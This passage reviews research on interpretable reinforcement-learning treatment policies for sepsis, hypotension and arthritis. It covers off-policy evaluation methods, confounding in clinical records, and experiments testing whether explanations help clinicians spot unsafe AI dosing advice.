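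This reduced 102,844 hourly records of low blood pressure to 19 regions. The team built an MDP with these regions as states and assumed that clinicians would follow their usual practice everywhere else. With so few states, ordinary value iteration finds the best policy. They solved the model three times, once with rewards based on blood pressure, once with rewards based on the risk of death after each treatment, and once with rewards based on survival at 30 days.

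All 19 recommendations fit on one chart, next to what clinicians did and the average readings in each region. The team could therefore inspect them one by one:

- **Region 2:** Blood pressure is only slightly low, and lactate (a sign of poor circulation when high) and urine output are not worrying. Clinicians tend to give vasopressors. The policy based on blood pressure agrees with them, but the other two recommend no treatment.
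- **Regions 6 and 7:** The policies tend to recommend both fluids and vasopressors. Patients in both regions have already had high doses of vasopressors, and those in region 6 have also had a lot of fluid and need extra oxygen, so more fluid could enter their lungs.
- **Regions 17 and 18:** Blood pressure is at its lowest. Clinicians are split, and two of the three policies recommend no treatment.

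The advice for region 2 is plausible, and it shows how the choice of reward can decide the treatment. A policy rewarded for raising blood pressure will give a drug that raises it, whether or not the patient needs it. The team wanted to investigate the advice for regions 6 and 7 further. For regions 17 and 18, the team suggests that treatment may be futile, but Gottesman and colleagues traced the same pattern to a flaw in sepsis records. The chart can't show which explanation is right, but it makes the pattern visible enough for readers to question.

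On the scale the team used to compare policies, where higher is better, current practice scored −0.67 and the three learned policies scored between −0.48 and −0.30. The effective sample size, which is roughly the number of patients whose records contribute to an estimate, was 705 to 785 for the learned policies and 1,000 for current practice. It was high for the learned policies because they stay close to what clinicians do. Clinicians' comments on an earlier version also seem to have helped. The survival-based policy's lead over current practice grew from 0.15 to 0.37 after the team revised the method, but one revision was to concentrate on patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65, so the two figures may not cover the same patients.

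This method's main idea also creates its weakness, because clinicians who treat two similar patients differently may be responding to a confounder missing from the records rather than disagreeing about the best treatment. The team read the notes for 50 patients whose clinicians had departed from the policy's advice and found general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular actions.

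Combining hours also means that the action label partly measures how slowly patients recovered. If a patient gets fluid in the first hour and a vasopressor in the fourth without leaving the region, the action is "both", and patients who stay ill longer have more time to receive both. A doctor can read a region's average readings but needs a computer to tell whether a particular patient belongs in it. Zhang and colleagues hope that experts could eventually turn validated recommendations into guidelines that need no computer, which would require replacing each region with a rule that staff can check.

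### Starting from what clinicians usually do

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson et al.) takes an even more cautious approach, building a policy from clinicians' most common treatments. It first fits a readable model of the behaviour policy.

An ordinary decision tree models treatment for rheumatoid arthritis poorly because most patients stay on the same drug. The tree first divides patients by their current drug, then repeats many of the same splits in every branch. Matsson and colleagues instead use one tree for the first visit, a second to predict whether a patient will switch, and a third to predict the new treatment. If a patient switches with probability $p$, and a share $q$ of those who switch move to a particular drug, the patient stays on the current drug with probability $1-p$ and moves to that drug with probability $pq$.

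In the arthritis data, patients with high disease activity were more likely to switch if they were taking no disease-modifying drug or only a conventional one. The most common changes can be written as a short rule:

- If the patient was taking no disease-modifying drug, start a TNF inhibitor alone.
- If the patient was taking a TNF inhibitor alone, or only a conventional drug, give a TNF inhibitor with a conventional drug.

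These trees predicted arthritis treatment better than a recurrent neural network, with an AUROC of 94.9 against 91.8. They scored slightly worse for sepsis, at 86.8 against 88.1, because sepsis treatment is continuous and doesn't divide naturally into staying on a treatment and switching to another.

The new policy keeps only the $k$ most common treatments in each state. If $k=1$, it always gives the most common treatment. If $k$ is 2 or 3, clinicians choose among the options, guided by how often each is usually given. In another version, the policy chooses whichever of the $k$ treatments had the best average outcome among similar patients.

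The team tested these policies on 1,565 arthritis patients with eight types of treatment, and on the first 24 hours of care for 11,482 sepsis patients with the usual 25 dose combinations. The arthritis reward was 10 minus the disease activity score at the next visit, so a positive value means low average disease activity. The sepsis reward was the AI Clinician's +100 or −100. The table shows averages over 50 random training-test splits of the data.

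| Policy | Arthritis value | Effective patients | Sepsis value | Effective patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' behaviour policy | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3 to 7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
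| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

Choosing treatments at random has the highest estimated value for sepsis, an absurd result based on an effective sample of about two patients. The impressive figures for some reinforcement learning policies are based on few more. The rows with effective samples in the hundreds show smaller gains but deserve more attention. In arthritis, always giving the most common treatment would lower the average disease activity score from 11.1 to 9.3, which crosses the threshold of 10 between moderate and low activity. In sepsis, keeping to the three most common treatments would raise estimated survival from about 85.8 to 87.6 per cent.

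Even these gains may not be real, because the usual treatment may look better than it is. Patients who receive it at every visit are often the ones with no complications, while patients who receive something unusual may have a problem that the records don't show. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences could bias their results, especially for the version that uses outcomes. The concern applies to the simplest version too, because it also compares patients who received typical care with those who did not.

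The most common action is usually to change nothing. Suppose 60 per cent of patients who switch choose the same new drug. A policy with $k=1$ will recommend that drug only if more than 62.5 per cent of similar patients switch. If half of them switch, the policy recommends that they all stay on their current treatment. Matsson and colleagues suggest raising the probability of switching by a fixed amount. This lowered estimated disease activity in most of their arthritis tests, but the estimates became much less certain.

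### Treatments that nobody uses

This method can never discover a treatment that clinicians don't already use, and if the usual treatment is wrong, the policy will make the mistake more consistent. Matsson and colleagues defend this restriction on the grounds that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value." The results in the table support their argument, because the reinforcement learning policies were free to depart further from common practice, and the data were not enough to tell whether the treatments they recommended were any good. Records contain no outcomes for a treatment that nobody received, so no method can learn its effects from them without assuming that it works like something else.

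The reply is weaker for treatments that are uncommon but still appear in many records. If 5 per cent of 10,000 similar patients received a drug, there are 500 outcomes to study, yet the drug may not be among the three most common. Decision regions would keep it as an option because they require a minimum number of similar patients who received it, rather than a high rank. A designer could change the behaviour-cloning method similarly to allow any treatment with enough records. That would still not explain why those 500 patients received an unusual treatment.

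Evaluating a treatment that has no patient records requires a trial. The bipolar trial assigned its options at random at both stages, so it produced evidence about all of them, even those psychiatrists would rarely have chosen. A policy built from common treatments can serve as the comparison in such a trial, because it puts current practice in writing and clinicians in different hospitals can follow it in the same way.

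## How can experts check a policy before it is used on patients?

A trial tests a new policy on real patients, so a hospital needs good reasons to expect a benefit before starting one. Those reasons mostly come from records of patients whom clinicians treated using their own judgment. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate the policy's value, but experts can't tell from a single number which patients the estimate depends on or whether the policy has the right goal. Several methods help them check both.

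### Weighting the patients who match

Importance sampling, a widely used form of off-policy evaluation, relies on patients whose clinicians acted as the target policy would have. It gives extra weight to those whose treatment was unusual for people in their condition, because they also represent similar patients who were treated differently.

Suppose a policy gives every patient a vasopressor early, and a hospital has records of 100 patients.

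| | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Received an early vasopressor | 10 | 40 |
| Survived after receiving it | 9 | 20 |
| Weight of each patient who received it | 5 | 1.25 |

Of the 50 patients who received the drug, 29 survived, or 58 per cent. This underestimates survival under the policy, because clinicians gave the drug mainly to severely ill patients and the policy would give it to everyone. Clinicians gave the drug to mildly ill patients with a probability of 0.2, so each of the 10 who received it gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. They gave it to severely ill patients with a probability of 0.8, so each of the 40 who received it gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Nine of the mildly ill recipients and 20 of the severely ill ones survived, so the weighted number of survivors is 9 × 5 + 20 × 1.25 = 70. The weighted number of patients is 10 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 100,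 so the estimated survival rate under the policy is 70 per cent.

For a whole course of treatment, the method multiplies the weights from every decision. If $\pi$ is the target policy, $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $r_i$ is patient $i$'s total reward, then

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the target policy always gives a single action, one different dose makes a patient's weight zero. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients the estimate is worth:

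$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the 50 matching patients are worth only 32, because ten of them carry half the total weight.

### When a few patients decide the result

When treatment involves many decisions, few patients will have been treated as the policy recommends throughout. If clinicians agree with the policy at 80 per cent of decisions, and each agreement is independent of the others, only about 1.8 per cent of patients match it through all 18 decisions in a sepsis record. If they agree half the time, about one patient in 262,000 does, and the larger of the AI Clinician's two databases had only 79,073 admissions.

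Matsson shows that this can be severe in rheumatoid arthritis. He built a policy in much the same way as the AI Clinician and evaluated it on an average of 779 patients, but the effective sample size was 3. It rose only to 5 when every treatment was given at least a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, so that a single mismatch no longer excluded a patient.

Even a large database can leave too small an effective sample for a reliable estimate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. For one policy, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21 per cent, far below the 10 per cent that the paper cites as a common minimum. The largest weight was about a thousand trillion.

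Fitted Q evaluation can use patients' records even when no patient's whole course of treatment matches the target policy. It trains a model to predict the value of each action in each state. Each round of training fits the model to the recorded reward plus its previous estimate of what would follow under the target policy, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. The model can combine parts of different patients' treatment, but its predictions are largely guesses where records are scarce. Doubly robust methods use importance weights to correct such a model's predictions, as Zhang, Laber and colleagues did when they compared decision lists.

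A useful check is to estimate a policy's value with different methods and compare the results. In the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q evaluation differed by 0.055 for one policy, which exceeded the researchers' limit of 0.02. After they adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007. Agreement is only partly reassuring because both methods use the same records and can share the same bias.

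The choice of evaluation method can change which policy looks best. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment, describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied greatly with the evaluation metric and the design of the MDP, and random policies sometimes beat learned ones. A designer who tries several evaluations and reports the most favorable one can therefore make a poor policy look good. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) guards against this by setting aside 500 patients for the final evaluation. It also uses three value models, trained from different random starts and fixed before scoring those patients.

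### Looking at typical patients

An expert can tell from an effective sample size of 3 that an estimate shouldn't be trusted, but not which patients the evidence is missing for. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) approaches this problem by modelling clinicians' behaviour with prototypes, a small set of real past patients to whom the model compares each new patient.

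Researchers evaluated a copy of the AI Clinician and a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Importance sampling suggested that both were better than clinicians' treatment, and that the policy that gave neither was best. Four models of clinicians' behaviour led to this absurd conclusion, so a better model was unlikely to correct it.

The prototype model used ten past patients as prototypes and based each prediction on the two most similar to the current patient. For each prototype, an expert can look at the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, organ-failure score and doses over time, and compare what clinicians would do next with what the policy would do. These checks exposed several problems.

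| Typical patient | Clinicians' usual treatment | The policy's advice | Problem with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably severe sepsis (prototype 3) | Aggressive treatment | No-drug policy: nothing | It ignores most of these high-risk patients, so the policy looks too good |
| Relatively healthy (prototype 7) | Nothing | AI Clinician: some fluid | The few patients who received fluid get very large weights |
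| Prototypes 6 and 9 | Never moderate fluid with a low vasopressor dose | AI Clinician: that combination | The estimate contains no evidence about this advice |

Matsson and Johansson also divided each policy's estimated value among the prototypes. For patients like prototype 9, the AI Clinician looked better than clinicians at the first decision and worse two decisions later. A committee could use this kind of breakdown to restrict a policy to patients for whom there is evidence.

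The prototypes made the model somewhat less accurate. It predicted clinicians' choices correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a recurrent neural network. In a sepsis simulator, where the researchers could calculate a policy's true value, estimates of that value were off by an average of 0.46 with a prototype model and 0.40 with an ordinary neural network. Survival counted as 1 and death as −1, so even the ordinary network's error was large, equivalent to 20 percentage points of survival.

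Matsson and Johansson inspected the prototypes themselves, so it isn't clear how well practising clinicians would do. The no-drug policy was also an easy test, because it is obviously wrong. Clinicians would find it harder to notice that a plausible combination of doses has no evidence behind it.

### Finding the records that move the estimate

Another approach is to send an expert straight to the records that matter most. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, calculate how much the estimate would change without each record:

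$$I_j=\hat V_{-j}-\hat V.$$

Here $\hat V$ is the full estimate and $\hat V_{-j}$ is the estimate without record $j$. In the vasopressor example, removing the one mildly ill patient who died after receiving the drug raises estimated survival from 70 to 73.7 per cent, a relative change of 5.3 per cent. Removing a severely ill patient who died raises it only to 70.9 per cent. With the 5 per cent threshold that the researchers used in their experiments, an expert would review the first death but not the second.

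The researchers mostly applied this check to fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from recorded transitions. Each transition consists of a patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the next state. An expert looks at the transitions that most influence the estimate and judges whether each is typical of such patients. If one isn't, the researchers can correct it, remove it or reject the whole estimate. No expert is needed when an influential transition leads to a state in which no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next, because the records then can't support an evaluation.

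Tests on a simulator of tumour growth under chemotherapy showed why expert judgement matters. In a dataset with no influential transitions, the estimate of the policy's value was within 1 per cent of the true value. Two other datasets contained influential transitions. In one, the estimate was wrong by 8 per cent, and the flagged patients had responded to treatment in a typical way. In the other, the estimate was wrong by 23 per cent, and the flagged patients were extreme outliers, which a cancer doctor should be able to recognise.

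Gottesman and colleagues then worked with an intensive-care doctor on real records of low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever clinicians had most often done for the 50 most similar patients, and the reward depended on the next blood-pressure reading. Of 6,863 transitions from 346 patients, the method flagged six. The paper describes two in detail:

- **A sudden low reading:** One patient's blood pressure dropped sharply, but nobody treated it. This transition alone had a 29 per cent influence on the estimate. The doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure, and decided that the reading was either an error or a brief dip of no importance.
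- **A late treatment:** Another patient's consciousness and blood pressure worsened, but the records showed no treatment until the next time step. The doctor attributed this to an error in the recorded time.

After the team replaced the low reading with the patient's last normal one and moved the second patient's fluids one step earlier, neither transition had enough influence to be flagged. This is strong evidence that the method can find errors worth correcting, since one doubtful reading had affected the estimate so much. But only one doctor took part, and nobody knows the policy's true value, so the study can't show how much closer the corrections brought the estimate to that value.

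The method also removes records one at a time, so it can miss errors that many records share. If 50 patients have the same recording error, removing any one of them may change the result very little. The flagged records depend on the evaluation method too. When the researchers applied three versions of importance sampling to the same simulated data, the five most influential patients were different for each. Experts should agree beforehand on what justifies a correction, or they may look harder for errors in records that make a favoured policy look bad.

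### Checking what the policy aims at

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's value is only as useful as the reward it measures. Experts can check a reward by comparing it with the goals that clinicians seem to pursue. Inverse reinforcement learning infers these goals by finding a reward that would explain the clinicians' recorded decisions.

Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, did this for low blood pressure, using 9,404 intensive-care stays. They first trained a model to predict a patient's condition two hours later under each combination of fluids and vasopressors. They then looked for a reward that would make clinicians' choices sensible in view of those predictions. To keep the reward readable, they made it a sum of separate curves:

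$$r(x)=f_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Each curve $f_j$ shows how the reward changes with one reading, $x_j$, such as blood pressure, so an expert can check the curves one by one. The curve for mean arterial pressure rose once pressure passed 65 mmHg and fell once it passed 100, which matches the normal range. The curve for lactate fell sharply once lactate passed 2, as it should.

A simpler version that allowed only straight lines matched clinicians' actions just as often (74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7). But its reward was higher for high lactate, low blood pressure and a lower level of consciousness, and the policy it produced gave only fluids and no vasopressors. Nobody could have found these faults from the accuracy figures, which is a strong argument for making rewards readable.

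The curved version also made mistakes, giving a high reward to a systolic pressure of about 200 and to low oxygen in the blood. A doctor would notice both mistakes immediately, but a policy trained to maximise this reward might not steer patients away from either state. Chang and colleagues judged the curves against clinical guidelines and a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. That shows whether the curves are medically reasonable, which is slightly different from whether they describe the goals of the clinicians in the records. When the team removed the part of the training that kept the policy close to clinicians' actions, accuracy fell to 12.9 per cent, so the recovered goals alone explained little of the policy's match with those actions.

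Blood pressure and laboratory results leave out much of what doctors mean by a good recovery, so *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* takes its reward from the discharge summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model read each summary, scored the patient's course from 1 (a rapid and possibly preventable death) to 5 (a good recovery), and wrote a short justification. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

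The team then trained a neural network to give each treatment step a reward, so that patients with better scores would have higher totals. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are two patients' totals, the basic model gives the probability that patient $i$ had the better course as

$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

A lead of 1 point makes this probability about 73 per cent. The resulting reward tracked days without organ support more closely than a reward based only on survival (correlations of 0.48 and 0.38), but it tracked deaths slightly less closely. Patients whose treatment was closer to the new policy's advice spent more days free of organ support. The same pattern appeared in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, but it was weaker.

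Experts can read the summaries, scores and justifications, but not the final reward, which is a neural network. The team made it partly visible by charting the reward for each combination of doses. For less severely ill patients, higher doses lowered the reward. Lower doses may be better for these patients, but the reward also depends on the treatment as well as the patient's condition, so it could be penalising drugs because patients who need more of them tend to do worse. Clinicians confirmed that the scores matched the summaries, but that doesn't rule out this problem.

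### When to start vasopressin

The OVISS study applies several of these checks to a question small enough for a doctor to follow. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for choosing each hour whether to start vasopressin.

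The policy was developed on data from 3,608 patients in five California hospitals and tested on data from 628 other patients in the same hospitals and 10,217 patients in 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. The table compares the policy with clinicians' decisions in the 227 outside hospitals. The last four rows show medians.

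| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure (SOFA) score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The policy's reward, estimated by importance sampling, was 31 points higher than that of clinicians' treatment, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 15 to 52. In the 628 California patients the difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129, so the data from that group alone don't show whether the policy was better or worse than clinicians' treatment. In a separate analysis of the outside hospitals, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower when clinicians' actions matched the policy's recommendations.

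To make the policy understandable, the team used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. The most important inputs were the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. These are sensible, but a doctor can't learn from the ranking at what dose or score to start the drug. The table is more informative because it shows that the policy advises starting the drug earlier, in less severely ill patients, and in far more patients. It gives no cut-offs, so a doctor would need a computer to follow the policy.

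The team also tested three rules that staff could apply themselves: start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, or when blood pressure is still low after 12 hours. All three were associated with higher mortality than clinicians' own decisions. These rules mostly wait until patients are very ill, whereas the learned policy starts earlier, so the result doesn't show that a readable rule must be worse. A short decision tree built from the four most important inputs would be a fairer comparison. The closest the study came to this was a rule that started vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began, which the team included as a check for false positives. That rule showed no clear association with mortality, so starting early in every patient may not explain the learned policy's apparent advantage.

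Kalimouttou and colleagues checked how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain their result. After allowing for everything they had measured, it would have to make clinicians more likely to act as the policy advised and patients less likely to die, or the reverse, each by a factor of 1.46. Applying the same formula to the end of their confidence interval closest to no effect gives about 1.27. Neither figure is very high for intensive care, where the source of an infection and how quickly doctors control it can matter a great deal. The study had no data on either of these.

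The link with mortality was also no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps, gave each part of the reward equal weight, or reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The large number of hospitals makes OVISS one of the more convincing studies of its kind, but these results justify a trial of the policy, not its routine use.

### Causes that nobody recorded

All of these checks assume that the records contain every important reason for a treatment. Matsson notes that no statistical test can confirm this. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), the assumption is likely false for the sepsis data that many of these studies use, because clinicians probably used information that isn't in the database.

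Doctors may stop vasopressors because a patient has improved, or because the patient is dying and the family has agreed to comfort care instead of intensive treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that intensive-care databases often show the same falling dose in both cases, with no label for the goal of care. A policy that imitates these records could learn to withdraw vasopressors from patients who are getting worse. Measuring how closely its doses match clinicians' doses wouldn't reveal this error, because the policy would have learned it by imitating those doses.

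The effect on an estimate can be large. In the vasopressor example, ten severely ill patients didn't receive the drug. Suppose eight of them had moved to comfort care and died, and one of the other two survived. The records show survival of 10 per cent without the drug and 50 per cent with it, so the drug seems to save many lives. Among patients whom doctors were still trying to save, survival was 50 per cent either way. Removing any one of the eight from the data would raise survival without the drug only to about 11 per cent, and a prototype would show a very sick patient who received no vasopressor, but not why.

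This could affect OVISS too. The policy recommends vasopressin for most patients, but a dying patient in comfort care is unlikely to start it. Such a patient would count as someone who died after doctors departed from the policy. The team's restricted analyses may have excluded some of these patients, but the article doesn't list goals of care among its variables.

An experienced doctor might suspect from the chart that a patient was receiving comfort care, much as the doctor in Gottesman and colleagues' study suspected that a time was incorrect. Reading a sample of patients' notes would help if the notes record the decision to give comfort care. The remaining uncertainty is a reason to randomly assign which patients receive the policy's advice, because unrecorded differences between the groups then tend to balance out.

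### What prospective trials have tested

Few learned treatment policies have been used on patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues didn't test theirs on patients, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

The cited examples of clinical testing come from diabetes. One is a system that advises people who inject insulin several times a day. Its developers tested it in simulation and then clinically. The other is the REINFORCE trial, which used reinforcement learning to personalise messages encouraging people to take their medication. A poorly chosen message does much less harm than a wrong vasopressor dose, so success in such a trial is little evidence that a sepsis policy would be safe.

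Randomised trials have tested vasopressin itself. In one, VASST, a subgroup analysis suggested that the drug might help more in less severe shock, which fits the learned policy's advice. But the evidence for a difference between the subgroups was weak (P = 0.10), and the trial compared drugs, not rules for when to start them.

Before a trial, a hospital can run a policy silently, without showing its recommendations to anyone treating the patient. This would show whether the data arrive in time and whether doctors reviewing the advice consider it safe. It can't show whether the advice improves survival, because patients still receive their usual treatment.

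The trial would have to be large. If following a policy reduced mortality from 40 to 35 per cent, investigators would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If doctors followed the policy for only half of their patients and the benefit halved, the investigators would need about 6,000 in each group.

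## Do explanations help clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice?

If doctors follow a policy for only half of their patients, it matters which half. A doctor who followed the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones would do better than one who followed them all. Explanations are supposed to help doctors tell good advice from bad, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

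An explanation that simply makes advice more persuasive can harm patients. Suppose a share $q$ of a policy's recommendations are bad, following a good one brings a benefit $g$, and following a bad one does harm $h$. If an explanation raises the share of good recommendations that doctors follow by $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ and the share of bad ones by $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$, the average gain per recommendation is

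$$(1-q)\,g\,\Delta_{\text{good}}-q\,h\,\Delta_{\text{bad}}.$$

Suppose 10 per cent of recommendations are bad, following a good one gives a benefit of $g$, and following a bad one does harm of 20$g$. If an explanation makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, good or bad, the average gain per recommendation is 0.09$g$ and the average loss is 0.2$g$, so patients are worse off. An experiment therefore has to include bad advice and measure how often doctors follow each kind.

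### Explained and unexplained sepsis doses

A team at Imperial College London, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, tested its advice on 86 intensive-care doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave each doctor 16 sepsis cases on a computer, the first four of them for practice. For each case, the doctor chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. There were four conditions, and every doctor experienced all of them with different patients:

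- the patient's data alone
- the data and a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation

The AI's advice influenced the doses doctors chose, but explaining it made no measurable difference. The team compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient. Compared with seeing only the data, seeing the advice changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and seeing the advice with an explanation changed it by 85. The vasopressor dose changed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation.

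These averages treat higher and lower doses alike, and nobody knew the right dose for any of the patients. The experiment therefore measured how much the advice influenced clinicians, not whether it improved treatment.

Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch between clinicians' ratings and their choices. A hospital therefore can't tell whether explanations work by asking its staff if they like them.

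The explanation itself was weak and unlikely to change many prescriptions. It listed the five patient readings that were closest to the average for the patient's cluster. If the patient's heart rate was almost exactly average for the cluster, for example, it would rank near the top whether or not it had any bearing on the dose. Several doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

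### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The team's next experiment used a wider range of explanations and included dangerous advice. It took place in a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Two papers report results from this experiment, so their findings are not independent. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses where 19 physicians looked. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) analyses what all 38 participants prescribed, including those 19.

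Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations:

- a description in words of how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, based on their $Q$ values
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five most influential readings
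- the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation

The physician could then change the prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The researchers had written all the advice attributed to the AI, but the physicians did not know this until afterwards.

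Eye-tracking glasses recorded fixations, moments when the gaze holds still. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, so they clearly noticed that something was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear increase in attention to the explanations, which averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. With 19 people, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. If those averages are per explanation, the four explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The study was too small to show that physicians ignored the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

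Ratings were again a poor guide to behaviour. Physicians rated the past patients the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet that explanation attracted the most attention relative to its size on the screen, perhaps because it contained the most text.

Physicians changed their prescription after seeing the advice in 105 of the 228 cases. Festor and colleagues also asked whether physicians would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The 92 per cent figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also includes cases where physicians did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Without that help, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

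Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe doses, which is only partly reassuring because those doses were deliberately extreme. They would probably catch fewer of the errors a real policy makes, such as a plausible dose that is wrong for the patient. The 29 per cent of safe doses they stopped is also hard to interpret, because "safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, and a physician who stopped one may have had a better dose in mind.

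Physicians can reject advice and still be influenced by it. The researchers measured influence as

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}},$$

which is 0 if the physician ignores the advice and 1 if the physician adopts it completely. This score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Suppose a physician starts with a vasopressor dose of 0.20. With an influence of 0.2, a safe recommendation of 0.25 would raise the dose to 0.21, and an unsafe recommendation of 0.60 would raise it to 0.28. The actual averages show a similar pattern, with vasopressor doses changing by 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. Some physicians who refused to let a machine give the dose may still have moved part of the way towards it.

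Neither paper can show whether the explanations helped. Every physician saw all four explanations every time, so there was no comparison group without them. The explanations for each patient were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they contained no flaw that appeared only when the advice was unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation; avoiding it would have required a larger experiment. The results show that physicians can often recognise an absurd dose from their own knowledge, but there is little sign that they relied on the explanations to do so.

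Asking a colleague may have been a better safeguard. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any advice and in 57 per cent after they saw unsafe advice. But colleagues can also mislead. When the nurse followed a script that urged physicians to accept an unsafe dose, two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

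Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, did include a comparison without explanations. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Clinicians made five choices without advice and twelve with it. Eight of the twelve recommendations were correct and four were wrong, and the researchers varied what came with them:

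- no explanation
- a "placebo" explanation, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a list of four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation
- relevant rules of thumb from experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia

Without advice, clinicians scored an average of 0.357. The table shows their scores with advice.

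| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.356 with the advice, almost the same as without it. They would have scored 0.667 if they had always taken the top recommendation. Correct advice helped them little, and wrong advice lowered their scores.

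None of the explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice. Clinicians shown the list of features scored lowest, and theirs was the only condition significantly worse than no advice. There is weaker evidence that the list itself made wrong advice more harmful. The fairest comparison is with clinicians given the same wrong advice without an explanation. They scored 0.298, against 0.262 with the list, and this gap is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure.

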